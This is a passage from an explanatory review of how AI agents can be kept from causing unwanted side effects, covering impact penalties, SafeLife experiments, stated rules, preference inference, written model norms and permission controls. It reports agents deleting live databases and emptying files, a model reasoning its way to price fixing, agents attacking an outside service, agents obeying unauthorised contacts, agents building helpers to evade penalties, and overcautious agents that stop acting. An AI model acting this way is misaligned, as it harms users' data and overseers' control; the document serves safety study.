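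Turner and colleagues ran a separate comparison in five worlds, each with a different behavior for the agent to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. Their full method, with the one-step baseline and a penalty for both gains and losses, passed all five tests. It used a perfect model of each world to plan nine steps ahead.

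Changing any one of these choices caused a failure. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent blocked the pallet and disabled the switch. When the baseline was inaction since the start, it put the vase back. When the penalty counted only losses, it disabled the switch. It also disabled the switch when it had no model for looking ahead, because the shutdown came too late for single-step comparisons to capture most of its effect.

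The two groups' results mostly agree. One exception is the off-switch world with the starting-state baseline, where Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone and Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. Attainable utility preservation with the one-step inaction baseline is the only combination that passed every test either group gave it, including the off switch. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to do equally well with the same baseline and a penalty for gains. If they are right, the choice of baseline and whether to penalize gains matter more than whether the measure counts states or goals.

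The winning combination passes these tests but can still be unsafe. An agent using it would leave the front door open, and the penalty would even discourage closing it. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing. Saving the vase would make several auxiliary goals easier to achieve, so the agent would be penalized, because the penalty counts gains as well as losses. None of the five test worlds includes a situation like this.

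### Language models in the box world

Language-model agents make the same mistake as simple ones when given only the visible score. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, described the box world in text to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash and told them to reach the target efficiently. Gemini took the direct route every time and Claude usually did. The direct route earns 45 visible points and the safe one 43, but their hidden scores, which reflect what the designer wants, are 35 and 43. Asking the agents to reason step by step made no real difference. When Gallego had Claude review its earlier attempts using only the visible score, it produced the rule "Never move away from the goal's direction".

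This is a harsh test of whether such models have common sense, because the description gave coordinates and rules of movement but no hint that anyone cared where the box ended up. A folder of family photographs gives plenty of hints that someone cares about it. Still, the result shows that a language model won't necessarily treat irreversible changes as bad in themselves, as an impact penalty should make it do. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in text versions of several of these test worlds, and training smaller models further on the visible reward didn't correct it.

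That training used only the visible reward, with no impact penalty. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied side effects in language-model agents by testing how the agents behave. The evidence that impact penalties work therefore comes mainly from agents that learned to play simple simulated games.

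## Obstacles to impact penalties outside small test worlds

In a simple simulated game, a designer can list every possible state, run the game forward with the agent doing nothing, and try several values of λ, but few real settings allow any of this.

### Effects that appear late

The one-step baseline can miss damage that comes later. For example, an agent might put a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase might break two steps later. Just after the action, the vase is intact whether or not it is on the belt. By the time it breaks, doing nothing for one step would no longer have saved it.

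The usual reply is to compare forecasts, as in the front-door example. Turner and colleagues' original method compared the forecasts at a single later step, which misses anything after that step. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones. A permanent loss that begins *k* steps after the action counts for γ<sup>*k*</sup> of its full size. If γ is 0.99, a loss after 100 steps counts for 37 per cent, and one after 500 steps for less than 1 per cent. A γ closer to 1 would give later damage more weight, but this would help only if the agent could forecast that far ahead.

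These forecasts also assume that the agent freezes after its current action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps but, in the forecast, can't prepare to land. A self-driving car that does nothing will crash, so the baseline is a disaster. They suggest forecasting with the agent's current plan, and having experts design a safe default to replace inaction, though experts can't always do this. The problem is less serious for most office work, where an agent that stops usually leaves the files as they are, but it returns if the agent stops halfway through moving a database.

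### Worlds where everything changes

In a chaotic system, a tiny disturbance can make a large difference later. An agent may change the weather just by walking around, so every ordinary action looks like a large impact. Lindner and colleagues argue that the agent will then do nothing unless the penalty weight λ is very small, which may be too small to prevent real damage. The problem is worse for agents that predict consequences better, because they foresee more of these differences.

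Describing the world by broad features, as Armstrong and Levinstein suggested, helps only partly, because the weather is a broad feature. A better reply is to compare probabilities. If the chance of rain on some future day is 30 per cent whether or not the agent walks across the room, the agent should get no penalty for that rain. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that worked this way.

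### The SafeLife experiments

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a test world with these difficult dynamics. It uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. The agent walks around adding and removing living cells, and earns points for filling blue squares or clearing red cells, depending on the level. Green patterns don't affect its score and are easily ruined. Some levels also have spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

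To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley let the world run for 1,000 more steps after the agent finishes and record how often each cell is alive. They do the same for a copy of the world in which the agent never acted, then calculate how much life would have to move, and how far, to turn one pattern into the other. Averaging over many steps removes most of the random differences between the two runs, much as comparing probabilities would. They use this measure only for scoring, because the agent has no simulator during training.

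A simpler penalty used in training subtracted λ points for each cell that differed from its starting value. In levels without spawners where the agent had to fill squares, raising λ from 0 to 1 reduced damage to green patterns from 35 to 21 per cent of the maximum, but the share of the task completed also fell, from 48 to 42 per cent. With λ at 2, damage was 13 per cent, but the agent completed only 27 per cent of the task.

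The simple penalty worked much worse with spawners. When the agent had to clear red cells, a λ of 0.5 reduced damage to green cells only from 28 to 23 per cent, while disruption of the yellow patterns rose from 9 to 91 per cent. The agent was destroying new cells to return the board to its starting state, the same kind of interference as taking the sushi. In levels where the agent only had to find the exit, even a λ of 0.1 reduced its success rate from 64 to 6.7 per cent without reducing the damage.

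In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, which has billions of states. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. The agent's one spare goal was to make that number high. It spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal from different situations, then trained on the real task with a penalty for changing that ability. The table compares this agent with one trained without a penalty.

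| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Fill squares, few green cells | Higher | 28% as many |
| Clear red cells | About the same | About 75% as many |
| Fill squares, more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
| Fill squares, with spawners | 11% higher | 39% as many |

This is the best evidence that the method can work outside tiny grids. The result with spawners matters most, because there the simple penalty usually left the agent with no reward. In two of the levels without spawners, however, the simple penalty prevented more damage than this method did. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on their training levels. Side effects tended to increase when the agents trained on more varied levels, but stayed below those of agents without a penalty.

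*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) uses SafeLife's side-effect signal differently, to train a separate safety agent that can carry over to other tasks.

### Setting the scale

The useful range of the penalty weight λ was wide in the world with 12 states, but Lindner and colleagues warn that it can be very narrow. A designer who lowers λ in steps until the agent starts working may therefore skip the useful range and go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues gradually raised λ to 0.1 during training. A final value of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

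Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let λ adjust itself while the agent works. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of harm, α, and after each action the program sets

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where ℓ<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, and η controls the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.1 and α at 0.05, a harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one, so λ holds steady when one action in 20 does harm. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate will be no higher than α, provided that the agent always has a harmless default action and that a large enough λ makes it choose that action.

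A designer can choose a tolerable rate of harm more easily than a value of λ. But λ rises only after the agent has done harm and someone has noticed, and some harms, such as losing the only copy of a company's database, may be unacceptable even once. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### Helper agents

According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), attainable utility preservation and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. An agent might therefore avoid the penalty by keeping its own options unchanged and building a helper to change the world for it.

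Suppose an agent could score a total of 20 on its spare goals. If it builds a helper that obeys its orders, it might then be able to score 60, and the penalty for that gain would be (60 − 20)/20, or 2, before multiplying by λ. But if the helper works only on the main task and ignores the agent's later orders, the agent's score on the spare goals might stay near 20, and the penalty would be almost zero. The helper could then do whatever the task rewards. Under the one-step baseline, the agent also gets no penalty for the helper's later actions, because the helper would continue even if the agent did nothing.

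Even a script can be a helper. In the Mythic Society case, the agent started one that deleted files in the background for four minutes. A forecast made when the script started would have included those deletions, and the agent would have lost the ability to recover the files, so the penalty could have applied at that point. Forecasting works less well if the helper is hard to predict, or if it harms other people without affecting what the first agent can do.

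Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which the first AI was never switched on. It deals with helpers better, because the helper wouldn't exist in that world. They also measure changes to the world, so the helper can't hide its impact by preserving the first AI's abilities. However, comparing the actual world with this baseline brings back the difficulty with chaos.

### Tasks that need a large change

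Krakovna and colleagues' answer to the omelette problem, a reward larger than the penalty, works less well as the necessary change gets larger. Suppose a task is worth *R* points and requires *D* units of impact. The agent will decline the task unless λ is below *R*/*D*, so the penalty for an avoidable accident of size *e* has to be less than

$$R \cdot \frac{e}{D}$$

If *D* is 50 and *e* is 1, the accident reduces the agent's reward by less than 2 per cent. If avoiding the accident would lower the reward by more than that, the agent will let it happen. An agent rebuilding a company's whole database therefore has less incentive to avoid damaging one unrelated table than an agent doing a small job.

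An impact penalty can count changes that the task requires. The best reply is to leave those changes out of the penalty, though someone then has to specify what the task requires.

### Can a measure of impact be neutral?

Impact penalties are supposed to work without anyone specifying which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is possible. They give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. Some reactions produce a lot of harmless oxygen, while others produce a little poison. The penalty favours the reactions that produce poison, and no value of λ corrects this. If λ is high, the AI shuts the plant, and if it is low, the AI still favours reactions that produce less waste by weight.

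Counting molecules or affected rivers instead of kilograms would change which reaction looks worse, but each of these measures also involves a choice about what matters. Measuring changes to a laptop involves the same kind of choice, since deleting a one-kilobyte file of passwords can do more harm than deleting forty gigabytes of temporary files. Penalties based on neutral measures would also discourage beneficial side effects, such as the plant removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

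Turner and colleagues' reply is that the measure doesn't have to identify what people value. It is enough for the ability to achieve many arbitrary goals to rise and fall together with the ability to achieve ours. They also prove a bound that holds for any goal worth between 0 and 1 point a step. If the agent can get from one state to another and back, and neither trip takes more than *k* steps, the highest score it can achieve differs between the two states by at most

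$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

The highest possible score is 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.97 and *k* at 5, the score for any goal can fall by at most about 14 per cent of that maximum, even if nobody thought to write the goal down.

The bound applies only to what the agent itself could achieve. Poison in a river may ruin the lives of people downstream without making it any harder for the plant's controller to pursue later goals. Arbitrary spare goals seem most likely to protect people when whatever harms them also limits the agent, as broken factory equipment would. So the argument against neutrality appears correct, but a penalty that isn't neutral can still prevent a good deal of harm. Designers could choose spare goals that reflect what people care about, but they would then have to write those values down, which was the original problem.

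### Penalties for language-model agents

Nobody appears to have trained a language-model agent with relative reachability or attainable utility preservation in their original forms. Several papers from 2026 use parts of the idea.

Overman and Bayati come closest to the formula. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play text adventures and rate the available actions at each step. Five copies of a smaller model also scored every action, each for a single concern such as harm or honesty. The penalty was the total amount by which these scores differed from those of a default action, the one with the fewest ethical violations. In one game, the rate of avoidable violations fell from 21.5 per cent without a penalty to 10.9 per cent with a target of 10 per cent, while the average reward fell from 54 to 49. The method replaces the spare goals with ethical judgements, so it relies on what the smaller models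 know about human values and isn't a neutral measure.

Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, penalise unrequested changes directly. They built 544 simulated environments with explicit records of their state and ran a reference solution for each task to find out what should change. The main part of the agent's reward is

$$\frac{\text{required changes made correctly}}{\text{all required changes} + \text{size of the unrequested changes}}$$

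If the task is to update Alice's address and the agent also changes Bob's, this comes to 1/2. If the agent makes all 20 changes a task requires plus one extra, it comes to 20/21, or about 0.95, so the penalty for a single mistake again shrinks as the job grows. A small model trained this way succeeded on 91.2 per cent of tasks in a customer-service benchmark, up from 84.4 per cent before training. These success rates don't show how much the penalty reduced side effects.

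Other researchers penalise the size of code edits. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, introduced small bugs into working programs, so that they knew the smallest possible fix. In training, a repair that passes the tests scores 0.1 minus the share of the code it changes unnecessarily, and a failed repair scores −0.2. On kinds of bug it hadn't trained on, the model trained with this penalty changed 5 per cent of the code unnecessarily, compared with 19 per cent after training on correctness alone. It also fixed slightly more bugs.

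*CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) used a similar reward to roughly halve the size of a model's edits, and the model's success rate mostly rose. But about 20 per cent of the trained model's outputs left the code unchanged, and it often failed to complete renaming that the task required. This resembles the behaviour of the SafeLife agents that stopped moving. Edit size is also a poor measure of harm, since changing one character in a path can make a script delete the wrong folder.

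*RLVP* (2026) penalises agents for breaking listed rules, such as a rule to read something before changing it. This reduced a small model's harmful actions about sixfold on a benchmark, though the model rarely completed the tasks. The method depends on a list of rules, which impact penalties were meant to make unnecessary.

The original penalties are hard to apply to language-model agents partly because nobody can list the possible states of a laptop connected to the internet. Estimating attainable utility doesn't require such a list, but it would take many trials. Suppose a designer chose five spare goals and, for each command, ran one trial per goal after the command and one per goal after doing nothing instead. A task of 100 commands would then need 1,000 trials.

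The agent also lacks a simulation of what would happen if it did nothing. *Planarian* (2026) discusses saving and branching the state of an agent's environment, so that the agent can try alternatives and undo mistakes. A branch in which the agent does nothing could provide this simulation, at least for files and databases that the system can copy, but not for people, such as a customer who has already read an email. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes two partial substitutes. A language model can imitate the tools and predict their results, or providers can label their tools as read-only or destructive, though the labels are only advisory.

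Finally, these agents act by writing text, and the wording is a poor guide to the effect. An agent can delete a folder with a short command, a long program or a web request, and the same short command can delete rubbish or the only copy of a thesis. A language model can often tell whether the files matter from their names and contents, but it does so using what it has learned about people, not the amount of change.

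## Stating or learning which changes people mind

An agent that knows what people want can avoid the changes they would mind and still make the others. Methods for giving agents this knowledge differ in how much work they require from people. The most demanding method is for someone to write down in advance what the agent must not change.

### Writing the list

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a software agent that is told by its user to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had copied to tape. The paper proposes two kinds of rule to prevent this.

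A "dont-disturb" rule applies at every step and overrides the user's order. Let *C* be the condition to protect, *W*<sub>0</sub> the world at the start and *W*<sub>j</sub> the world after the agent's *j*th action. The rule requires that

$$W_0 \models C(x) \;\Rightarrow\; W_j \models C(x) \quad \text{for every object } x \text{ and every step } j$$

where ⊨ means that the condition is true in that world. For the full disk, the condition is that each file either has a copy on tape or still exists. The agent only has to avoid new violations. If a rule makes somebody's files private and one of them is already public, the agent can leave it public. As a result, no two rules can conflict, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

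The agent checks each deletion against every rule before adding it to its plan. If the deletion would break a rule, the agent looks for a way to prevent that, such as copying the document to tape first. If it finds none, it looks for another plan, and if every plan breaks a rule, it refuses the order.

A "restore" rule applies only at the end of the plan, and the user's order overrides it. For example, an agent that decompresses old mail to search it must compress it again afterwards, unless the user asked for decompressed mail. Restore rules therefore distinguish changes the agent should undo from changes it was ordered to make, which the inaction baselines for impact penalties fail to do. With restore rules for the positions of doors and vases, an agent would close the front door on its way to the shop, but it would not put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, because it was ordered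 to take the vase off.

The agent can still leave a mess, because it plans how to reach its goal before it plans how to clean up. It may pick a method that makes a permanent mess when another method would have made none. Weld and Etzioni found that this didn't happen in the cases they investigated, since most software commands are easy to reverse.

The main weakness is that the list is never complete. A rule about files doesn't protect databases or mailboxes, and adding those would still leave out whatever nobody thought of. The rule doesn't even fully protect files, since an agent can empty a file without breaking the rule, as long as the file still exists. An agent did this to a source file on VeriHarm-Bench. Similarly, the PocketOS rule against destructive git commands did not literally cover a storage volume.

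The method also assumes that the agent has complete and correct information and that only the agent changes the world. An agent that mistakes a production volume for a test copy would see no conflict with a rule that protects production data.

### Asking about what the list leaves out

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) deals with gaps in the list by classifying each feature of the world as free to change, locked or unknown. The agent may change an unknown feature only after the user says it is free.

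In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet. On other routes it has to open a door, and on some of these also move a box that might contain something fragile. The robot doesn't know whether the user would allow any of this, and asking about every object would be tedious for the user.

The robot first works out which questions could matter. It plans as if every unknown change were allowed, and finds that the best plan dirties the carpet. It then plans again with changes to the carpet forbidden, and the new plan involves the door and one of the boxes. It keeps forbidding changes to different combinations of features until its plans involve no new ones. One box and one door never appear in any plan, so the robot has no reason to ask about them. On a laptop, an agent looking for disk space could skip questions about tiny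 folders for the same reason.

If the robot may interrupt the user only once, to ask about at most *k* features, it has to choose among possible questions. Let *u*(*q*, *F*) be the value of the best safe plan after the user answers question *q*, if *F* is the set of changes the user would in fact allow. The maximum regret of *q* is

$$\text{MR}(q) = \max_{q',\,F}\,\big[\,u(q',F) - u(q,F)\,\big]$$

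A question's maximum regret is the most the robot could lose by asking it instead of a better one. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose a detour already known to be safe takes 20 steps, crossing the carpet takes 6, and going through the door takes 9. The robot may ask about the carpet or the door, but not both. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the door is free, so it walks 20 steps instead of 9, a regret of 11. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is locked and the carpet is free, so it walks 20 steps instead of 6, a regret of 14. It should therefore ask about the carpet.

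Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and found them faster when the questions covered more carpets. Designers can use approximations to choose the question without making the robot less safe, because the robot still changes nothing without permission. A poor question only makes the robot less likely to find a shorter route.

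The method fails if the agent's list of features leaves out something important, because the agent can't ask about a change it doesn't know it is making. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) gives the example of an agent that pushes a box over a rug and dirties it, unaware that this is a problem. The proposed remedies are to let the agent learn from the user's feedback and to change the environment to make the damage less likely. If the agent learns on the real rug, it may dirty the rug before it gets any feedback.

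A yes or no may also be too simple, since a user might allow an inside door to stay open only while the outside door is shut. Sometimes the agent knows of no safe plan. For this case, Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, have the agent ask about as few changes as possible until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

### Inferring preferences from the state of the world

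People may not need to answer questions if their surroundings already show what they care about. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the middle of the room. The vase is intact even though Alice has been moving around the room. Someone who didn't care about vases might well have broken it, so the robot infers that Alice does care.

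The method describes Alice's preferences by a list of weights, θ, with one weight for each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases. It assumes that Alice usually chooses actions that suit her preferences but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of finding the room in its present state, *s*<sub>0</sub>, is then

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

where the sum covers every history τ that could have led to that state. The method looks for the weights that best explain the present state, while favouring small weights. It then adds the resulting reward to the one the designer wrote.

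An intact vase can be strong evidence that Alice is careful. As a simplified example, suppose a careless person has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the vase each time they cross the room, and a careful person never breaks it. The vase would survive 20 crossings by a careless person with probability 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 per cent. It is therefore about eight times as likely to be intact if Alice is careful as if she is careless.

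Shah and colleagues compared this method with two impact penalties in small simulated rooms.

| Room | Penalty on any change | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's shortest route | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase |
| Toy train that moves by itself | Breaks the train to stop it moving | Leaves the train alone | Leaves the train alone |
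| Train that needs a new battery | Lets the train stop | Lets the train stop | Puts in a battery |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase | Breaks the vase |

In the battery room, the designer rewarded only reaching the door. Both penalties counted using up a battery as damage. The inference method used the fact that one battery was already gone and the train was still running, which suggested that Alice was willing to use up batteries to keep it going. The method could therefore allow a side effect that Alice wanted.

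The method fails in the last room. The vase was nowhere near Alice's shortest route, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The method therefore gave the vase almost no weight, and the robot walked over it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she could have broken the vase. Shah and colleagues give a larger example. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is there in spite of what they do, so the method would not infer that they want it.

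This is a serious limitation for software agents. A vase on a busy path survives only if people are careful, but a file stays on a disk until somebody deletes it. An agent therefore can't tell from survival alone that forty gigabytes of untouched photographs matter more than forty gigabytes of forgotten installation files. Captions, albums or a second copy on another drive would be better evidence that somebody values the photographs, because they took effort to create.

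The method can also infer too much. In one test room, a robot with no assigned task saw apples in a basket and began picking more. That was the desired behaviour there, but a robot might also carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it.

These experiments gave the robot a full model of how the room worked and a handwritten list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models. Its agent could reproduce a specific skill from a single state in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. This is progress towards realistic settings, but copying a skill is only indirect evidence that an agent could learn what to leave alone.

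### Keeping future tasks possible

Rewarding an agent for being able to do future tasks asks even less of people. Nobody has to list protected objects or answer questions, and the agent doesn't need traces of past behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues add the following reward to the one for the current task:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s)$$

*F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task will be task *i*, and *V*<sub>i</sub>(*s*) is how well the agent could do that task starting from state *s*. β sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one. *D* is 1 when the current task ends and a small constant before then.

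Without a baseline, this reward would make the agent take the sushi from the customer. The full method therefore gives points only for goals the agent could also have reached if it had done nothing so far.

The exact calculation worked well in small worlds. Larger worlds would require a learned approximation, which was less reliable. An agent using the approximation still interfered with the sushi 0.05 times per run on average, compared with 0.64 without the baseline. It also broke the vase 0.12 times per run and cornered the box 0.22 times.

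The method goes wrong when the imagined tasks don't match what people will want. Krakovna and colleagues treat every possible goal state as equally likely. Suppose a laptop agent considers 1,000 equally likely tasks, could do them all equally well, and needs the photographs for ten of them. Deleting the photographs would reduce its reward for future tasks by only 1 per cent. If a third of the owner's future requests will need the photographs, the loss should be about 33 times as large.

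Lindner and colleagues point out that someone still has to specify which tasks the agent might want to do later. The agent could learn the probabilities from human feedback, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest, but that would again give people more work. The owner might also treasure the photographs without ever wanting an agent to do anything with them.

### Written norms for language models

Language models already have much of the knowledge these methods try to supply, because they have learned from human writing. Developers also write down norms and train the models to follow them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training, but acknowledges that the models don't always live up to it.

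Much of the guidance for Claude concerns scope. It should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". If a user asks it to fix one bug, it should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. It should generally hold unrequested actions to a higher standard than requested ones, and consider whether any harm would be reversible. In agentic tasks, it should avoid "actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm in the world", even if a user asks for them. OpenAI's Model Spec also recommends controlling side effects.

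Askell and Carlsmith mostly prefer good judgement to strict rules. Their seven absolute prohibitions cover things like weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure, but not deleting a user's data. They argue that situations often arise that a rule's writers didn't foresee, and that training a model to follow a narrow rule can have broad effects on its character. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn that it is the kind of system that cares more about protecting itself than about the user's needs.

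They also say that clear rules make the most sense when errors would do great harm. That is a good argument for a firm rule against destroying the only copy of something without permission. But a model would still need judgement to apply it, for example to see that emptying a file can be as bad as deleting it.

A model can also break a norm that it can state. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way to fixing prices in a business test, although it had earlier called the practice unethical.

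Besides knowing what people want, an agent has to know whose wishes count, or it may follow those of the wrong person. Lia and Dipta gave agents explicit system-level instructions and then added messages from people who had no authority to change the task. In one case, the user had chosen a new password, and a contact emailed the agent telling it to use a different one. Such messages made the stronger group of models fail 55 per cent of the tasks they had previously passed.

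### What alignment training changes

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues were unsure how well an agent could learn from human oversight to avoid side effects. They expected this to depend on how varied the training situations were and how well the agent generalised from them.

The best evidence so far is that biased reasoning dropped when Anthropic further trained a copy of Mythos 5 to accept legitimate obstacles. The test scenarios were not in the training, so the model had generalised to some extent.

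Anthropic also found that biased reasoning has generally decreased with each release since the Claude 4 series, and that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 have the lowest rates. The company suspects that better training exercises caused the decrease. That fits the experiment, but released models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from the trend how much the exercises contributed.

The evidence on recklessness is weaker. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm less often than Mythos 5 in simulations, but so did two older models. No published experiment isolates the effect of alignment training on how often models cause such harm.

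Good test results also don't guarantee good conduct in new situations. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment as severe as what it later found in Mythos 5. Those tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was real and others that it was simulated. The company has since added one.

Training for caution can also make a model less useful, and Anthropic left some of these exercises out of Mythos 5's training partly because of this concern. Users would complain about an agent that constantly stopped to ask permission.

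### An ambiguous request

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but not to ask more questions than necessary "for simple agentic tasks". Both instructions apply to a request to free some space on a laptop, because the request is simple and also ambiguous.

Let *p* be the chance that the owner would mind a deletion, *H* the cost of the loss if so, and *c* the cost of asking. If the owner's answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask whenever

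$$p\,H > c$$

Suppose answering a question takes the owner two minutes. The agent should ask before deleting a cache that takes ten minutes to rebuild only if the chance that the owner would mind is above 20 per cent. If the owner would rather lose 1,000 hours of work than the family photographs, *H* is at least 60,000 minutes, and the agent should ask before deleting them if there is more than one chance in 30,000 that the owner would mind. Agents can't reliably estimate probabilities that small, so in practice they should always ask before destroying something irreplaceable.

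This rule also gives some protection against biased reasoning. During questioning about its attack, Mythos 5 lowered its estimate of the probability that the target was real from 5 per cent to 2 per cent or less. Either figure would be a reason to stop if the threshold were one in 30,000. But an agent that convinces itself there is no risk, or never considers that the files might matter, won't ask. Approval prompts enforced by software don't depend on the agent's estimate.

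Asking takes longer when there are many doubtful items. Fifty separate questions at two minutes each would take the owner 100 minutes. A single list of the largest folders would take much less time, though the owner might approve it without reading it carefully. If the owner is asleep, an answer could take eight hours, but the agent can usually delete the obvious rubbish in the meantime and leave the photographs until morning.

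The agent can also reduce the harm from a wrong guess, as Weld and Etzioni's agent does when it copies a document to tape before deleting it. If the photographs had a reliable backup that took 30 minutes to restore, *H* would fall to 30 minutes, and the agent would need to ask only if the chance that the owner would mind was above about 7 per cent. It would still need permission to put the backup somewhere, since uploading family photographs to an outside service could go beyond the request.

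## Permission limits, approvals and undo

An agent that decides when to ask for approval protects only what it recognises as worth protecting. Software outside the model can block, delay or reverse an action regardless of what the model believes or intends. The basic ideas behind these controls date from the shared computers of the 1970s.

### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it as one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), because it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". Applying it doesn't require knowing why an agent might go wrong. If the PocketOS token had been limited to its intended purpose of managing web domains, the agent could not have used it to delete the database.

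Access can also be limited in time. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a system that withdraws each permission as soon as the part of the job that needed it is over.

Another of the eight principles is to start from no access and add permissions, rather than start from full access and list prohibitions. Somebody soon notices a mistake in a list of permissions because it usually blocks something legitimate, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps unnoticed. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that found 69.0 to 98.6 per cent of them fragile, depending on the kind of gap. Weld and Etzioni's lists of things to protect are incomplete for the same reason.

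Least privilege doesn't prevent an agent from doing harm with the access it has been given. Saltzer and Schroeder compare files that share one permission to diamonds kept in one vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of them.

### A permitted action on the wrong object

A permission covers a kind of action on a group of objects, such as writing to the files in a folder. A harmful side effect is often a permitted action on the wrong object in that group. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders. That protects the rest of the laptop, but the agent can still empty the wrong file in the folder. In Chen and colleagues' example, the agent needed to write to the merged file, but permission to edit the folder containing both files would have covered the source file too.

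Read-only access to the source file would have prevented that accident. But someone would have had to work out before the run which files the task should change, and on a large job that may be impossible. Even a separate permission for every file wouldn't stop an agent from writing the wrong thing to a file it's allowed to change.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes "make clean && make". A file in each project defines what "clean" removes, so the same command deletes only files that the computer can regenerate in one project, but deletes the source code and its history in another. A rule that checks only the command must treat both projects alike, so it either allows the loss or blocks routine work.

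People also want limits that permissions can't express. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, used a language model to pick out 870 security rules from 481 public files of instructions for Claude Code. Only about 4 to 16 per cent of the rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how closely the control had to match. The controls can match commands and file paths, so they can enforce a ban on one named command, but they can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" because they can't check a file's contents for secrets. A developer who writes such a rule gets no warning that only the model's judgement will apply it. Yan's method missed about a third of the rules in the files, so the percentages cover only those it found.

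Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers on the security of agents' actions, and none of those on access control dealt with overeager actions during harmless tasks. Most security work is about keeping intruders out, whereas an overeager agent already has legitimate access.

### Separate environments and isolated workspaces

Keeping test and live systems apart stops an agent's experiments from reaching customers, as long as the passwords are separate too. The PocketOS agent was working in the test environment but could access a key to the live one. Separation also doesn't help when a job requires changing the live system.

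An isolated workspace, or sandbox, goes further by giving the agent its own copy of the files and restricting its network connections. Anthropic believes none of its four cybersecurity incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. At OpenAI, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI now runs high-risk code inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and restricts the code's network access at two independent layers, so that if one fails, the other still applies.

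Isolating an agent in a copy of the user's files doesn't prevent harmful changes to that copy. If the agent empties a file there, the original is safe only until somebody copies the results back. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts or discards them. The user can then review the actual changes, which is easier than predicting them from the agent's commands. But a user who accepts a thousand changes at once may still miss the emptied file.

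### How carefully people approve

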